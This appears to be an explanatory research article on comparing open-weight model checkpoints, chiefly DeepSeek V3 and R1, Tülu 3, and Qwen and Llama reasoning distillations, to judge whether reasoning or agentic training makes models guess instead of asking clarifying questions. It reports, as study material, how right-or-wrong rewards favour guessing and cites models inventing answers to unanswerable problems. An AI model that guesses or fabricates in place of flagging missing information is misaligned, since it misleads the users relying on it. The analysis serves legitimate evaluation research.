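# Comparing open-weight model checkpoints before and after agentic reinforcement learning

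## What a checkpoint comparison is and what it can show

An underspecified request lacks information needed to determine what the user wants. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to book a flight to London without specifying the budget, departure time or acceptable number of layovers. The agent can ask for these details, or it can make plausible assumptions and buy a ticket.

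Whether a model guesses or asks when a request is underspecified depends partly on its training. Many people suspect that reinforcement learning, which is used to train recent reasoning models and agents, makes models guess more and ask less. Researchers can investigate this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because developers often publish several checkpoints built on the same pretrained network. A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights from one point in training. A researcher can give the same underspecified requests to a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, then compare their clarification rates. The clarification rate is the share of responses, or of task attempts, in which the model asks the user for missing information. This comparison is easy to run but harder to interpret, because two published checkpoints seldom differ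 only in reinforcement learning.

### Asking, abstaining and refusing

Much of the available evidence concerns abstention, which is broader than asking a clarifying question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from answering the question directly as abstention. In one of its examples, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. "I don't know" and "that depends on her weight" would both be abstentions, and so would the clarifying question "how much does she weigh?"

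If questions to the user count as abstentions, a model can abstain less overall while asking more. Suppose a model abstains on 50 of 100 requests before training, and 10 of those abstentions are questions. After training it abstains on 35, of which 15 are questions. A study that records only abstention would report the decline and miss the increase in questions. The mix of test questions also matters, because asking the user doesn't help when nobody knows the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues group their questions into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. The user could supply what is missing mainly in the last two.

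A reward can also treat the two behaviours differently. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a training method for questions that may be unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for explicitly abstaining and the full reward only if it also correctly names what is missing. On an answerable question, it loses a point for saying "I don't know". Naming the missing information is close to asking for it, although no user replies during this training.

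Refusing on safety grounds is different from abstaining under uncertainty. When a model declines to book a flight with a stolen credit card, the request is clear, and further detail from the user would not normally change the response. Kirichenko and colleagues separate abstention under uncertainty from refusals over policy, safety or copyright. A scorer that counted both together would also pick up changes in safety training.

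### The stages of training

Developers usually train a model in roughly the following order, though many models skip a stage or repeat one.

1. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text in a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts.
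3. Preference tuning moves the model towards responses that people or other models preferred, for example by direct preference optimization (DPO). An instruct model, which follows instructions and chats, has typically gone through SFT and preference tuning.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model generates several solutions, a verifier gives each one 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the update makes rewarded solutions more likely. Developers use this stage to make reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.
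5. Agentic reinforcement learning uses multi-step tasks in which the model calls tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and earns reward for the outcome.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, is a shortcut to a reasoning model. The resulting checkpoint can reason at length without having gone through any reinforcement learning itself, so readers can't tell from the word "reasoning" in a model's name how it learned to reason.

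Reasoning training and agentic training differ in what happens after the model responds. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional reinforcement learning for language models as a one-step decision problem, in which the model receives a prompt, produces one response and gets one reward, and the episode ends. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts many times in an environment it can only partly observe. Each action, whether text or a tool call, changes what the model observes next, and the reward comes when the task is complete or, in some set-ups, for progress along the way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes agentic training, where the results of tool calls enter the model's reasoning, from conventional training, which relies on text the model produces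 on its own.

This difference could either encourage or discourage clarifying questions. In one-step training, a question ends the episode before anyone can answer it. An agentic episode can continue after a question, and Zhang and colleagues list user messages among the things an agent may observe, but the developer has to include a user in the environment. If the environment has only a code repository and unit tests, no one can reply, however many steps the episode allows. A finding about reasoning training therefore can't be applied to agentic training without further evidence, and knowing that training was "agentic" isn't enough to tell whether questions were answered.

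### Why training might favour guessing

A training task might leave out one detail, with no user present to supply it and a program that gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else. Asking for the detail would then earn 0, while a guess that is right 30% of the time would earn 0.3 on average.

This gap changes a model's behaviour under GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. As *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) explains, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If half the responses ask a question and half guess, the average reward is 0.15. Questions score 0.15 below that average. Guesses score 0.15 above it on average, with correct ones 0.85 above and wrong ones 0.15 below. GRPO therefore penalises a question as much as a wrong guess and reinforces only the correct guesses.

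*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about which answer is correct. It also finds that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's code patch passes unit tests. Benchmarks are not training rewards, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, which brings the incentive into training. It also notes that requests for clarification earn no credit. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) notes that on ordinary benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one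 that would have asked.

Two things could weaken the effect in practice. First, a group of guesses provides no training signal if every reward is 0. With groups of eight, this happens about 85% of the time if each guess has a 2% chance of being right, but only 6% of the time if the chance is 30%. Training should therefore discourage asking mostly when the model has a reasonable chance of guessing the missing information. Second, many training tasks probably have no missing information, because a program can check an answer most easily when the task is complete. A reward of 0 for asking is appropriate on those tasks. Training on them would reduce asking on underspecified requests only if the habit of answering at once spreads to those requests. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that something like this explains their results.

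There is better evidence that changing the reward changes the behaviour, at least for abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports training the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty. The model rarely abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

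Bottman and Oblomkov tested how well such rewards predict the outcome of training. In one set-up, a small model solves grade-school mathematics problems and earns a fixed reward *b* for saying "I don't know". If an attempted answer succeeds with probability *p* and then earns *r*, the simple prediction is that the model will keep attempting answers when *pr* is greater than *b*. Across seven conditions, including logic puzzles and code checking, attempts had not collapsed by the end of any run that started above this threshold. The prediction was less reliable just below it. In one logic condition, where attempts initially earned 95% of the fixed reward on average, the model attempted fewer answers at first in all four runs, then returned to attempting them because training had raised its success rate. The initial rewards therefore do not settle the outcome, which probably means that even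 a modest reward for asking clarifying questions can become too small to encourage them as a model gets better at guessing.

Now put a user into the training task. Dong and colleagues state the rule for a rational choice between asking and acting, using the value of information from decision theory:

```
net value of a question = expected result after the answer
                          − expected result of acting now
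                          − cost of the question
```

Asking is worthwhile when this is positive. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time once it has the user's answer, and asking carries a penalty of 0.05. Guessing still yields 0.3, but asking now yields 0.85, so the net value of asking is +0.55, compared with −0.3 without a user. If the missing detail is so predictable that guessing succeeds 88% of the time, the net value drops to −0.03 and the model should go ahead without asking. If guessing succeeds 30% of the time and an unanswered question leads to failure, the user must also reply in more than about 39% of cases for asking to be worthwhile.

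Dong and colleagues apply their rule while the model is running, not during training, but the same arithmetic holds for a reward. Researchers train some agents with simulated users, as in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), but having a user present does not guarantee that an agent learns to ask. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents that learned to skip confirmation from an ideal simulated user. The expected sign of the effect therefore depends on the training environment, which makes it important to measure the effect.

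### From an observed difference to a training effect

Comparisons of released checkpoints resemble what epidemiologists call natural experiments. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines these as events or processes outside a researcher's control that divide a population into groups with different exposure. In 2018, for example, the Scottish government set a minimum price for alcohol, and researchers compared trends in deaths and hospital admissions there with those in England, which had no such policy. The approach works if the groups are otherwise similar. Some authors use a stricter definition and require that exposure be as good as random.

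In a checkpoint comparison, the researcher downloads models that the developer has already trained. The developer decides which model receives reinforcement learning, and that decision is far from random. A developer preparing a reasoning release may well change the fine-tuning data and the prompt format at around the same time.

The quantity of interest is the clarification rate of one model with the training, minus the rate of that same model without it. The quantity at hand is the difference between the rates of two released models. One can write the relation as

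```
observed difference = effect of the training under study
                    + effect of other training data
                    + effect of prompt and settings
                    + effect of scoring
```

Other training data covers any other training that only one model received, such as different SFT examples or a newer round of preference tuning. Prompt and settings include the system prompt, the sampling temperature, the limit on response length, and whether the model has a tool for contacting the user. Scoring contributes if researchers judged the two models by different rules, or if one judge makes more errors on one model's responses. Each of the last three terms is a confound, a difference other than the training under study that could explain the result. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen et al., 2026) warns that open-weight reasoning models in general have this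 problem, because two checkpoints may differ in training signal, reasoning style and compute budget at the same time, and a benchmark score reflects the whole system of model, prompt, decoder and judge.

Suppose the clarification rate is 40% for the earlier model and 20% for the later one. Reinforcement learning could account for the entire 20-point drop. The drop could also consist of −15 points from other data, −8 from the prompt, −2 from scoring and +5 from reinforcement learning, in which case the training made the model ask for clarification more often. A reader cannot tell from the two published rates which of these happened.

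The total difference between the earlier and later set-ups always equals the sum of the differences from changing one thing at a time, but the size of each difference may depend on the order of the changes. If a system prompt that invites questions strongly affects an instruct model but hardly affects a reasoning model, the measured effect of training depends on which prompt the researcher used, and there is no single number to report. Chance also adds some error. With 100 requests per model, a difference between 30% and 20% has a standard error of about 6 points.

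### Parents and siblings

How much the term for other training data matters depends on lineage, the record of which checkpoint a developer trained from which, and with what data and method. Kirichenko and colleagues used a family with an unusually complete record. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and includes Tülu 3, a series whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage:

```
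Llama 3.1 base
├── Tülu 3 SFT
│   └── Tülu 3 DPO
│       └── Tülu 3 RLVR
└── Llama 3.1 Instruct
```

A parent is the checkpoint from which a developer trained another. Tülu 3 DPO is the parent of Tülu 3 RLVR, and only the RLVR stage lies between them, so other training data does not contribute to the difference. Because the developer kept the weights from before that stage, the same model can be tested with and without the training, whereas a person cannot both take a drug and not take it. The two checkpoints still need to be tested with the same prompts and scoring. The result also describes a single training run on mathematics and checkable instruction-following, and training on other tasks might have given a different result.

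Two checkpoints are siblings if they share a parent and neither was the starting point for the other. Comparing siblings such as Tülu 3 SFT and Llama 3.1 Instruct is useful because it holds the architecture and pretraining data fixed, but differences between them can come from anything the two teams did after the split. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are also siblings, although they look like a before-and-after pair.

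## DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the chat model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Both have 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion of them for each token. R1 writes a long chain of thought before its answer, but V3 usually does not. According to DeepSeek, both were trained from the same base model, so V3 is not the checkpoint from before R1's training.

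### How the two models are related

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) explains that DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base, the pretrained network. DeepSeek built V3, a separate instruct model, on the same base, so V3 is not an earlier checkpoint of R1.

V3 had also already learned from an R1-type model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on 1.5 million examples, and the reasoning examples came indirectly from an internal R1 model. DeepSeek used that model's responses, together with ordinary ones, to train expert models for areas such as mathematics and code, then kept the experts' good solutions as training data for V3. V3 then went through its own reinforcement learning, in which programs checked some answers and a reward model scored others, so it is not a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning either.

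The borrowed reasoning data probably made a difference. DeepSeek tested its effect on an older model, V2.5, by replacing short reasoning examples with examples from the experts. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average response became about twice as long. Data that changes a model's responses this much could also change how often it asks questions.

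R1's training data in turn came partly from V3. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data and had V3 rewrite some of R1's reasoning examples and judge pairs of responses for R1's reward model. The internal R1 that helped train V3 must have predated the published R1, which depends on V3.

The lineage looks like this, with Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 standing for intermediate checkpoints that DeepSeek evaluated but did not publish:

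```
DeepSeek-V3-Base
├── DeepSeek-V3     SFT on 1.5 million examples, then RL
├── R1-Zero         RL only
├── Dev1 → Dev2     SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL
└── Dev3 → R1       SFT on 800,000 examples, then RL
```

Accounts differ on which checkpoint Dev3 was trained from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the large round of SFT that produced Dev3 as a continuation from Dev2. Guo and colleagues state in their appendix that both rounds of SFT started from V3-Base, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's reasoning, agrees. The developer's statement seems the better evidence. If it is right, R1's weights never went through the reinforcement learning that produced Dev2, and R1 instead learned to imitate Dev2's outputs before going through one stage of reinforcement learning.

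### Which steps could change asking

R1's pipeline starts with SFT. DeepSeek collected a few thousand reasoning problems, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept the readable ones that ended in the correct answer. Human annotators and V3 then rewrote them in a conversational style. A response that asked the user for information would not have passed the filter, so the examples teach the model to go straight to solving the problem. The dataset is small, though, and its influence on R1 is indirect.

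DeepSeek trained Dev1 with reasoning RL to produce Dev2. The tasks covered mathematics, code, science and logic, and the rewards depended on whether the answer was right, with no credit for asking clarifying questions. A small extra reward encouraged the model to reason in the language of the problem. Most of the tasks were exam or competition problems that included all the necessary information, so if Dev2 asks fewer clarifying questions than Dev1, the main reason is probably that habits learned on these tasks spread to other requests. The most likely exceptions are about 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, because people reporting bugs may leave out details.

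Of the four steps, the large round of SFT seems the most likely to make the model ask fewer questions. Dev2 generated solutions to many more problems, and DeepSeek again kept only the correct ones, which make up about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples. The rest cover writing, factual questions, translation and other general requests. Conversations in the dataset average barely more than one round, so few can show a model asking a question and then using the reply. DeepSeek also wanted the chain of thought to begin with the user's situation, including needs the user had not stated. A model that looks for unstated needs might notice missing information and either ask about it or make a plausible assumption. Examples with no second turn seem more likely to teach the model to assume.

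The final RL stage could have had the opposite effect. It ran for 1,700 steps, and in the last 400 DeepSeek added general requests with rewards from models of human preferences. To build the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of responses and kept 66,000 pairs in which V3 clearly preferred one. DeepSeek instructed V3 that when a request is ambiguous, it is "more helpful and appropriate to ask for clarifications or more information" than to answer on assumptions. R1's training therefore included some incentive to ask. The strength of that incentive depends on how many requests were ambiguous and how faithfully V3 applied the instruction. DeepSeek based this stage on the one it had used for V3, so V3 may have had a similar incentive. If it did, comparing V3 with R1 would miss part of the effect.

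Between Dev3 and R1, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares chat responses, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. The final stage clearly could change how the model responds to ordinary requests, even in four hundred steps.

Guo and colleagues did not measure clarification rates at each stage, but they did measure IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions about its form. The results show how misleading a comparison of siblings can be:

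| Comparison | Training in between | IFEval score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base → R1-Zero | Reasoning RL | 58.6 → 46.6 | −12.0 |
| Dev1 → Dev2 | Reasoning RL | 71.7 → 72.0 | +0.3 |
| Dev3 → R1 | RL with reasoning and preference rewards | 78.1 → 83.3 | +5.2 |
| V3 → R1 | None (siblings) | 86.1 → 83.3 | −2.8 |

The only RL stage that R1 itself went through raised the instruction-following score by 5.2 points, although the last row alone could be read as showing that reasoning training slightly weakened instruction-following. Reasoning RL lowered the score considerably when DeepSeek applied it to the base model, but barely changed it after a little SFT. The effect of RL on asking could also depend on the starting checkpoint and the reward.

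### V3-Base and R1-Zero

V3-Base and R1-Zero are the closest DeepSeek has published to a true before-and-after pair. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning (GRPO), with no SFT, and gave rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

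It is hard to measure how often V3-Base asks questions, because a base model does not consistently write as one speaker. Given "Book me a flight to London", it might extend the user's request or turn the text into a travel article. It might also write a sensible clarifying question, followed by the user's reply and a booking confirmation. A researcher would have to decide whether to count that as asking.

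One solution is to put every request into the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. In it, a user asks a question and an assistant solves it, reasoning first and then giving the answer between set markers. Both checkpoints then get the same prompt, and V3-Base can clearly use it to some extent, since R1-Zero's training started from V3-Base with this template. But a prompt stating that the assistant solves the question discourages the model from asking the user anything. If V3-Base asked in only 2% of cases under this template, the rate could hardly fall further, and a finding of no change would mean little. A prompt that invites questions would avoid this problem, but R1-Zero never saw such a prompt in training.

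A researcher could also show the base model sample conversations. The model would learn from them to stop after its own turn, but it would also learn whether to ask, which is the behaviour under study.

Even a careful measurement would cover two models that few people use as assistants, V3-Base and R1-Zero. R1-Zero scores 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 70.0% for V3. V3-Base is not entirely free of assistant behaviour, since Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI models among the web pages in its pretraining data. If it asks questions, it may have learned to from those answers. A fall in the rate after reinforcement learning would be evidence about the effect of reasoning training, but weaker evidence about its effect on a model that has already learned to chat.

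### Why the pair tells us little about agents

R1's reinforcement learning had one step per task. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the code against test cases only to calculate the reward, and the model could not look at the results and try again. Guo and colleagues state that R1 cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators. They also report doing little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long.

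Even a perfect comparison of V3 and R1 would therefore be evidence about reasoning training and not about agentic training.

### Studies that test V3 and R1

We found no study that gives both V3 and R1 ambiguous, incomplete or unanswerable requests and counts their clarifying questions. Several studies are similar enough that readers could mistake them for such a comparison.

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui et al., 2026) compares reasoning models with chat models across the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. It tests general knowledge, instruction-following and refusal of harmful requests, and concludes that learning to reason at length substantially reduces helpfulness and harmlessness. On IFEval, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 77.26%, while s1.1-32B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it, scores 37.34%.

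The DeepSeek model in the results is R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct after SFT on data from R1's pipeline. It scores 76.89% on IFEval, compared with 89.83% for the Llama model. This is a fair comparison of a model before and after training, but the training was distillation, with no reinforcement learning. The results contain no scores for V3 or for R1 itself. An earlier version of the study, by Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), gave scores for R1, including 83.92% on IFEval, but none for V3. Both versions state that the effects of large-scale reinforcement learning are hard to assess because developers haven't released intermediate checkpoints.

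None of these tests measures how often a model asks the user questions. The study's closest measure is the share of harmful requests that a model rejects. Zhao and colleagues made QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, skip its chain of thought by closing the reasoning section before the model had written anything. It then rejected 59.65% of jailbreak attempts, up from 10.65%, with no change to its weights. V3 and R1 also differ in whether they reason before answering, so a gap between them could depend heavily on that difference.

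Two studies directly compare V3 and R1 on refusals, and they disagree. Guo and colleagues wrote 560 risky questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and had GPT-4o label the responses to all 1,120. V3 rejected 8.1% and R1 5.6%. With DeepSeek's external filter on, R1 rejected more than V3, 27.3% to 25.4%. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used a different set of risky questions in Chinese and found that R1 refused 67.60% and V3 59.83%. The choice of questions, the scoring rule and the software around the model evidently affect these results more than the difference between the two checkpoints does. Even if the studies agreed, safety refusals would be poor evidence about clarification.

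*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also comes close, testing five reasoning models on 1,000 mathematics problems that have no answer, some because key information is missing. Three of the models have "R1" in their names, but they are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's data. There are also benchmarks for asking questions, such as *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025), which introduces puzzles that a model can solve only by asking for missing information. However, a model could ask good questions when a puzzle requires them and still guess when a user leaves something out. The next section covers R1's scores on questions with a missing premise, alongside the Qwen2.5 and Llama comparisons.

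### DeepSeek's later releases

DeepSeek has since moved from separate chat and reasoning models towards agents. It updated the chat model in March 2025, as V3-0324, and the reasoning model in May, as R1-0528, both still built on V3-Base. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that R1-0528 added support for function calling, which lets developers connect the model to outside tools. The paper also describes V3.1-Terminus, from September 2025, as a single model with thinking and non-thinking modes that can also carry out multi-step searches and agentic tasks.

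A model that can call tools may have learned to do so from SFT on examples of tool use rather than from agentic reinforcement learning. Among these releases, V3.2 (December 2025) is the clearest case of agentic reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek reported using reinforcement learning to train it on agentic tasks in many synthetic environments.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), evaluators compared two ways of answering 869 questions with V4-Pro. Letting the model search as an agent won 61.7% of the comparisons, and supplying it with retrieved documents won 18.3%. Both methods used the same checkpoint, so the result measures the value of agentic search, not the effect of agentic training. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), V3.2 in its reasoning mode was right on 85.0% of unsolvable puzzles and 67.3% of solvable ones, but the study compares it with other developers' models, not with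 an earlier DeepSeek checkpoint.

DeepSeek has published base models for V3 and V3.1. V3.1-Base is V3-Base after further pretraining, mostly on longer texts, so comparing R1 with V3.1 also involves two different base models. Comparing V3.1 with its own base would avoid that problem but combine the effects of all its SFT and reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of agentic training, researchers would need the checkpoint from just before it began, which DeepSeek did not publish for either V3.1 or V3.2.

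## Qwen2.5 and Llama models before and after reasoning fine-tuning

Smaller open-weight models allow cleaner before-and-after comparisons than V3 and R1. Several teams have fine-tuned Qwen2.5 or Llama instruct models on long written reasoning and released the resulting models, so researchers can give the same questions to each reasoning model and its parent. Two studies from 2025 did this with questions that lack necessary information, and in both, the reasoning models mostly abstained much less than their parents. Neither study counted clarifying questions separately from other abstentions. The reasoning models in these pairs were trained to imitate examples, without further reinforcement learning.

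### Problems with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested models on mathematics problems that nobody could solve from the information given. Their definition starts from a question *Q* and a set of premises *P*. *F(P, Q)* is the set of answers to *Q* that follow logically from *P*, and *P′* is what remains of *P* after the removal of one premise. *P′* and *Q* form a missing-premise problem if

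```
|F(P, Q)| = 1   and   |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1
```

Removing information from the full problem, which has exactly one answer, leaves a reduced problem with none or several. For example, one problem asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Without the sprint length, the weekly distance can't be determined.

The study uses four sets of problems:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
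- 300 elementary word problems from SVAMP with their questions swapped, so that a story about cookies ends by asking about pencils
- 582 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, each with one number removed
- 58 competition problems from MATH-500, each with one premise removed

GPT-4o judged whether the last two paragraphs of each response stated that information was missing. Asking for the information counted as abstaining. In one problem, for example, Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the model had to find the original price. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, replied that it needed to know the discount and offered to finish the calculation if the user supplied it.

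The table gives the share of problems on which each model abstained.

| Model | Formulas | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0% | 88.3% | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% |

On GSM8K, s1.1 abstained 28 percentage points less often than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the difference was larger on SVAMP. On MATH, both models abstained 15.4% of the time, because the problems are hard enough that the instruct model also seldom detected the missing information.

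On the formula test, the 2-point difference between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and the instruct model is one formula out of 50. The judge was also told to count a formula with variables as an answer, so a model that replied "it is just ln(a + b)" was marked as failing to abstain, although it had not made anything up. In other failures, the model did make up a value. When asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, s1.1 eventually read the letters as Greek numerals and answered 63.

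R1's low rates show that it often answers when it should not, but Fan and colleagues did not test V3, so their results don't help compare the two models.

The reasoning models usually noticed that something was wrong. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o search each chain of thought for the first sign of doubt that the problem could be solved. On the GSM8K problems, s1.1 expressed such doubt in every response, typically in the first or second step, and R1 did so in 95.5% of responses. Both still gave an answer in more than 80% of cases. Reasoning training seems to have changed what the models do after noticing a gap more than their ability to notice one. If so, a prompt or reward that encourages asking might get them to ask questions again fairly easily.

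### Which models are parents

The drop from 44.0% to 16.0% on GSM8K is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1, which was fine-tuned from it. The drop from 44.0% to 24.6% is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek lists as starting from the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled model therefore never received the instruct model's instruction tuning. Distillation may have made the model abstain less, or the Qwen team's instruction tuning may have taught more abstention than DeepSeek's data did. Testing the base model could help decide between these explanations, but it would run into the same difficulties as testing V3-Base.

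Fan and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B, which the Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning. It abstained on none of the 50 formulas and on 56.3% of the SVAMP problems, the lowest rates of any model in the study. These rates are only weak evidence that reinforcement learning reduces abstention, because the Qwen team did not publish the checkpoint from just before that stage, and s1.1 abstained almost as rarely on SVAMP (57.0%) after supervised fine-tuning alone.

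### AbstentionBench's two pairs

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers many more subjects. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which some questions call for abstention. They also altered three mathematics and science benchmarks by deleting everything before the final question. AbstentionBench has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A language model judges each final response.

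The study compares two reasoning models with the instruct models from which their developers fine-tuned them, so both are parent-and-child pairs:

| Parent → reasoning model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1.1-32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |

Recall fell by 28 and 20 percentage points. The paper reports the average fall as 24%, a figure others often quote, which means 24 percentage points. The two models lost 39% and 30% of their parent models' abstentions.

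The fall also appeared on the mathematics and science datasets, where one might expect reasoning training to help a model detect incomplete problems. Those questions lack context that a user could supply, so they are more relevant to clarification than the overall averages. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) notes that the averages group several kinds of abstention under one yes-or-no label.

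The absolute abstention rates depend heavily on how the researchers removed the information. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, abstained on 91% of AbstentionBench's altered GSM8K questions, while none of the GSM8K rates that Fan and colleagues report in their text exceeded 56%. AbstentionBench removes the whole story, which leaves an obviously incomplete question, whereas Fan and colleagues removed a single number, so the problem still looks normal. s1.1 still abstained much less than its parent on both kinds of question.

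### A fall without reinforcement learning

Kirichenko and colleagues call the difference within each pair an effect of "reasoning fine-tuning", and readers could easily take this to mean reinforcement learning. In fact, both reasoning models came from SFT on reasoning traces, which are written-out chains of thought followed by an answer. The developers of s1.1 used about 1,000 traces from R1, and DeepSeek used the much larger dataset from R1's own pipeline. A fall in abstention therefore does not require reinforcement learning on the model being tested. (The same study also tested Tülu 3 after each training stage and did find a drop after RLVR, which a later section covers.)

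Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, because R1 was trained with it before generating the traces. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that the problem begins when developers reward correct answers without limiting length enough, and then spreads to other models through distillation. They tested the distillation part by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses to undefined formulas. On the GSM8K problems, the model then produced much longer responses and abstained less.

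The parent model and the change in training are both known, so this experiment is good evidence that SFT can reduce abstention. It is an extreme case, though. R1 abstained on only 3 of the 50 formulas in the main test, so nearly all of the training examples probably showed a model answering an unanswerable question, whereas ordinary reasoning data consists mostly of solvable problems.

On the SVAMP problems, R1 abstained 84.3% of the time. Of the two models trained on R1's outputs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B abstained 88.3% of the time and s1.1 57.0%, so the choice of examples and the starting model must matter as well as the teacher. s1.1 may have abstained less partly because it was trained only on reasoning problems, while DeepSeek's data also included general requests. Training on any large set of solvable problems may also teach a model to answer, whoever wrote the solutions. Researchers could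 test this by fine-tuning the same instruct model on equally long solutions from people, or from a model that had never gone through reinforcement learning.

The results from these pairs may not generalise to other reasoning models, because a model can reason at length and still abstain as often as good chat models do. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 55.7% of the altered GSM8K problems and 30.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 46.9% and 15.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published how the two models are related, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of training either.

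### Reasoning length and the forced ending

The AbstentionBench pairs differ in how their responses were generated as well as in their weights. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed the reasoning models about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then inserted the marker that ends it, along with a phrase such as "Final Answer:", and let the model complete its response. The instruct models answered without interruption. The inserted phrase might lead a reasoning model to give an answer when it was about to conclude that the question was incomplete.

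One of the printed examples shows how this could happen. The question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but leaves out the ladder's length. s1.1's chain of thought mentioned the omission several times, tried various lengths, and broke off while still comparing the four answer options. After the inserted phrase, the model answered with option B.

On the mathematics and science datasets, the researchers also had s1.1 always pick the most likely next token, because this improved its accuracy, but they sampled from most other models with some randomness. This difference probably had little effect on abstention. The researchers tested s1.1 at several reasoning limits and found similar trends with and without randomness, although accuracy was generally higher without it.

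It is unclear how much of the fall the forced ending explains. The researchers varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens without changing its weights. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with the limit, but abstention did not improve on the altered GSM8K questions and got worse on UMWP, another set of unanswerable word problems. If cutting the model off made it guess, a longer limit should have improved abstention. However, the inserted phrase was present at every limit, so this test cannot show its effect. The longest limit may also have been too short, since s1.1's responses to the incomplete GSM8K problems in the missing-premise study averaged 5,024 tokens.

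The forced ending may have made the AbstentionBench differences somewhat larger, but two other results suggest that a large difference would probably remain without it. R1-Distill-Llama-70B often stopped reasoning on its own in fewer than 512 tokens on the altered GSM8K and UMWP questions, but still abstained on them much less than its parent did. Fan and colleagues, who describe no forced ending, found a 28-point fall for s1.1 on their GSM8K problems.

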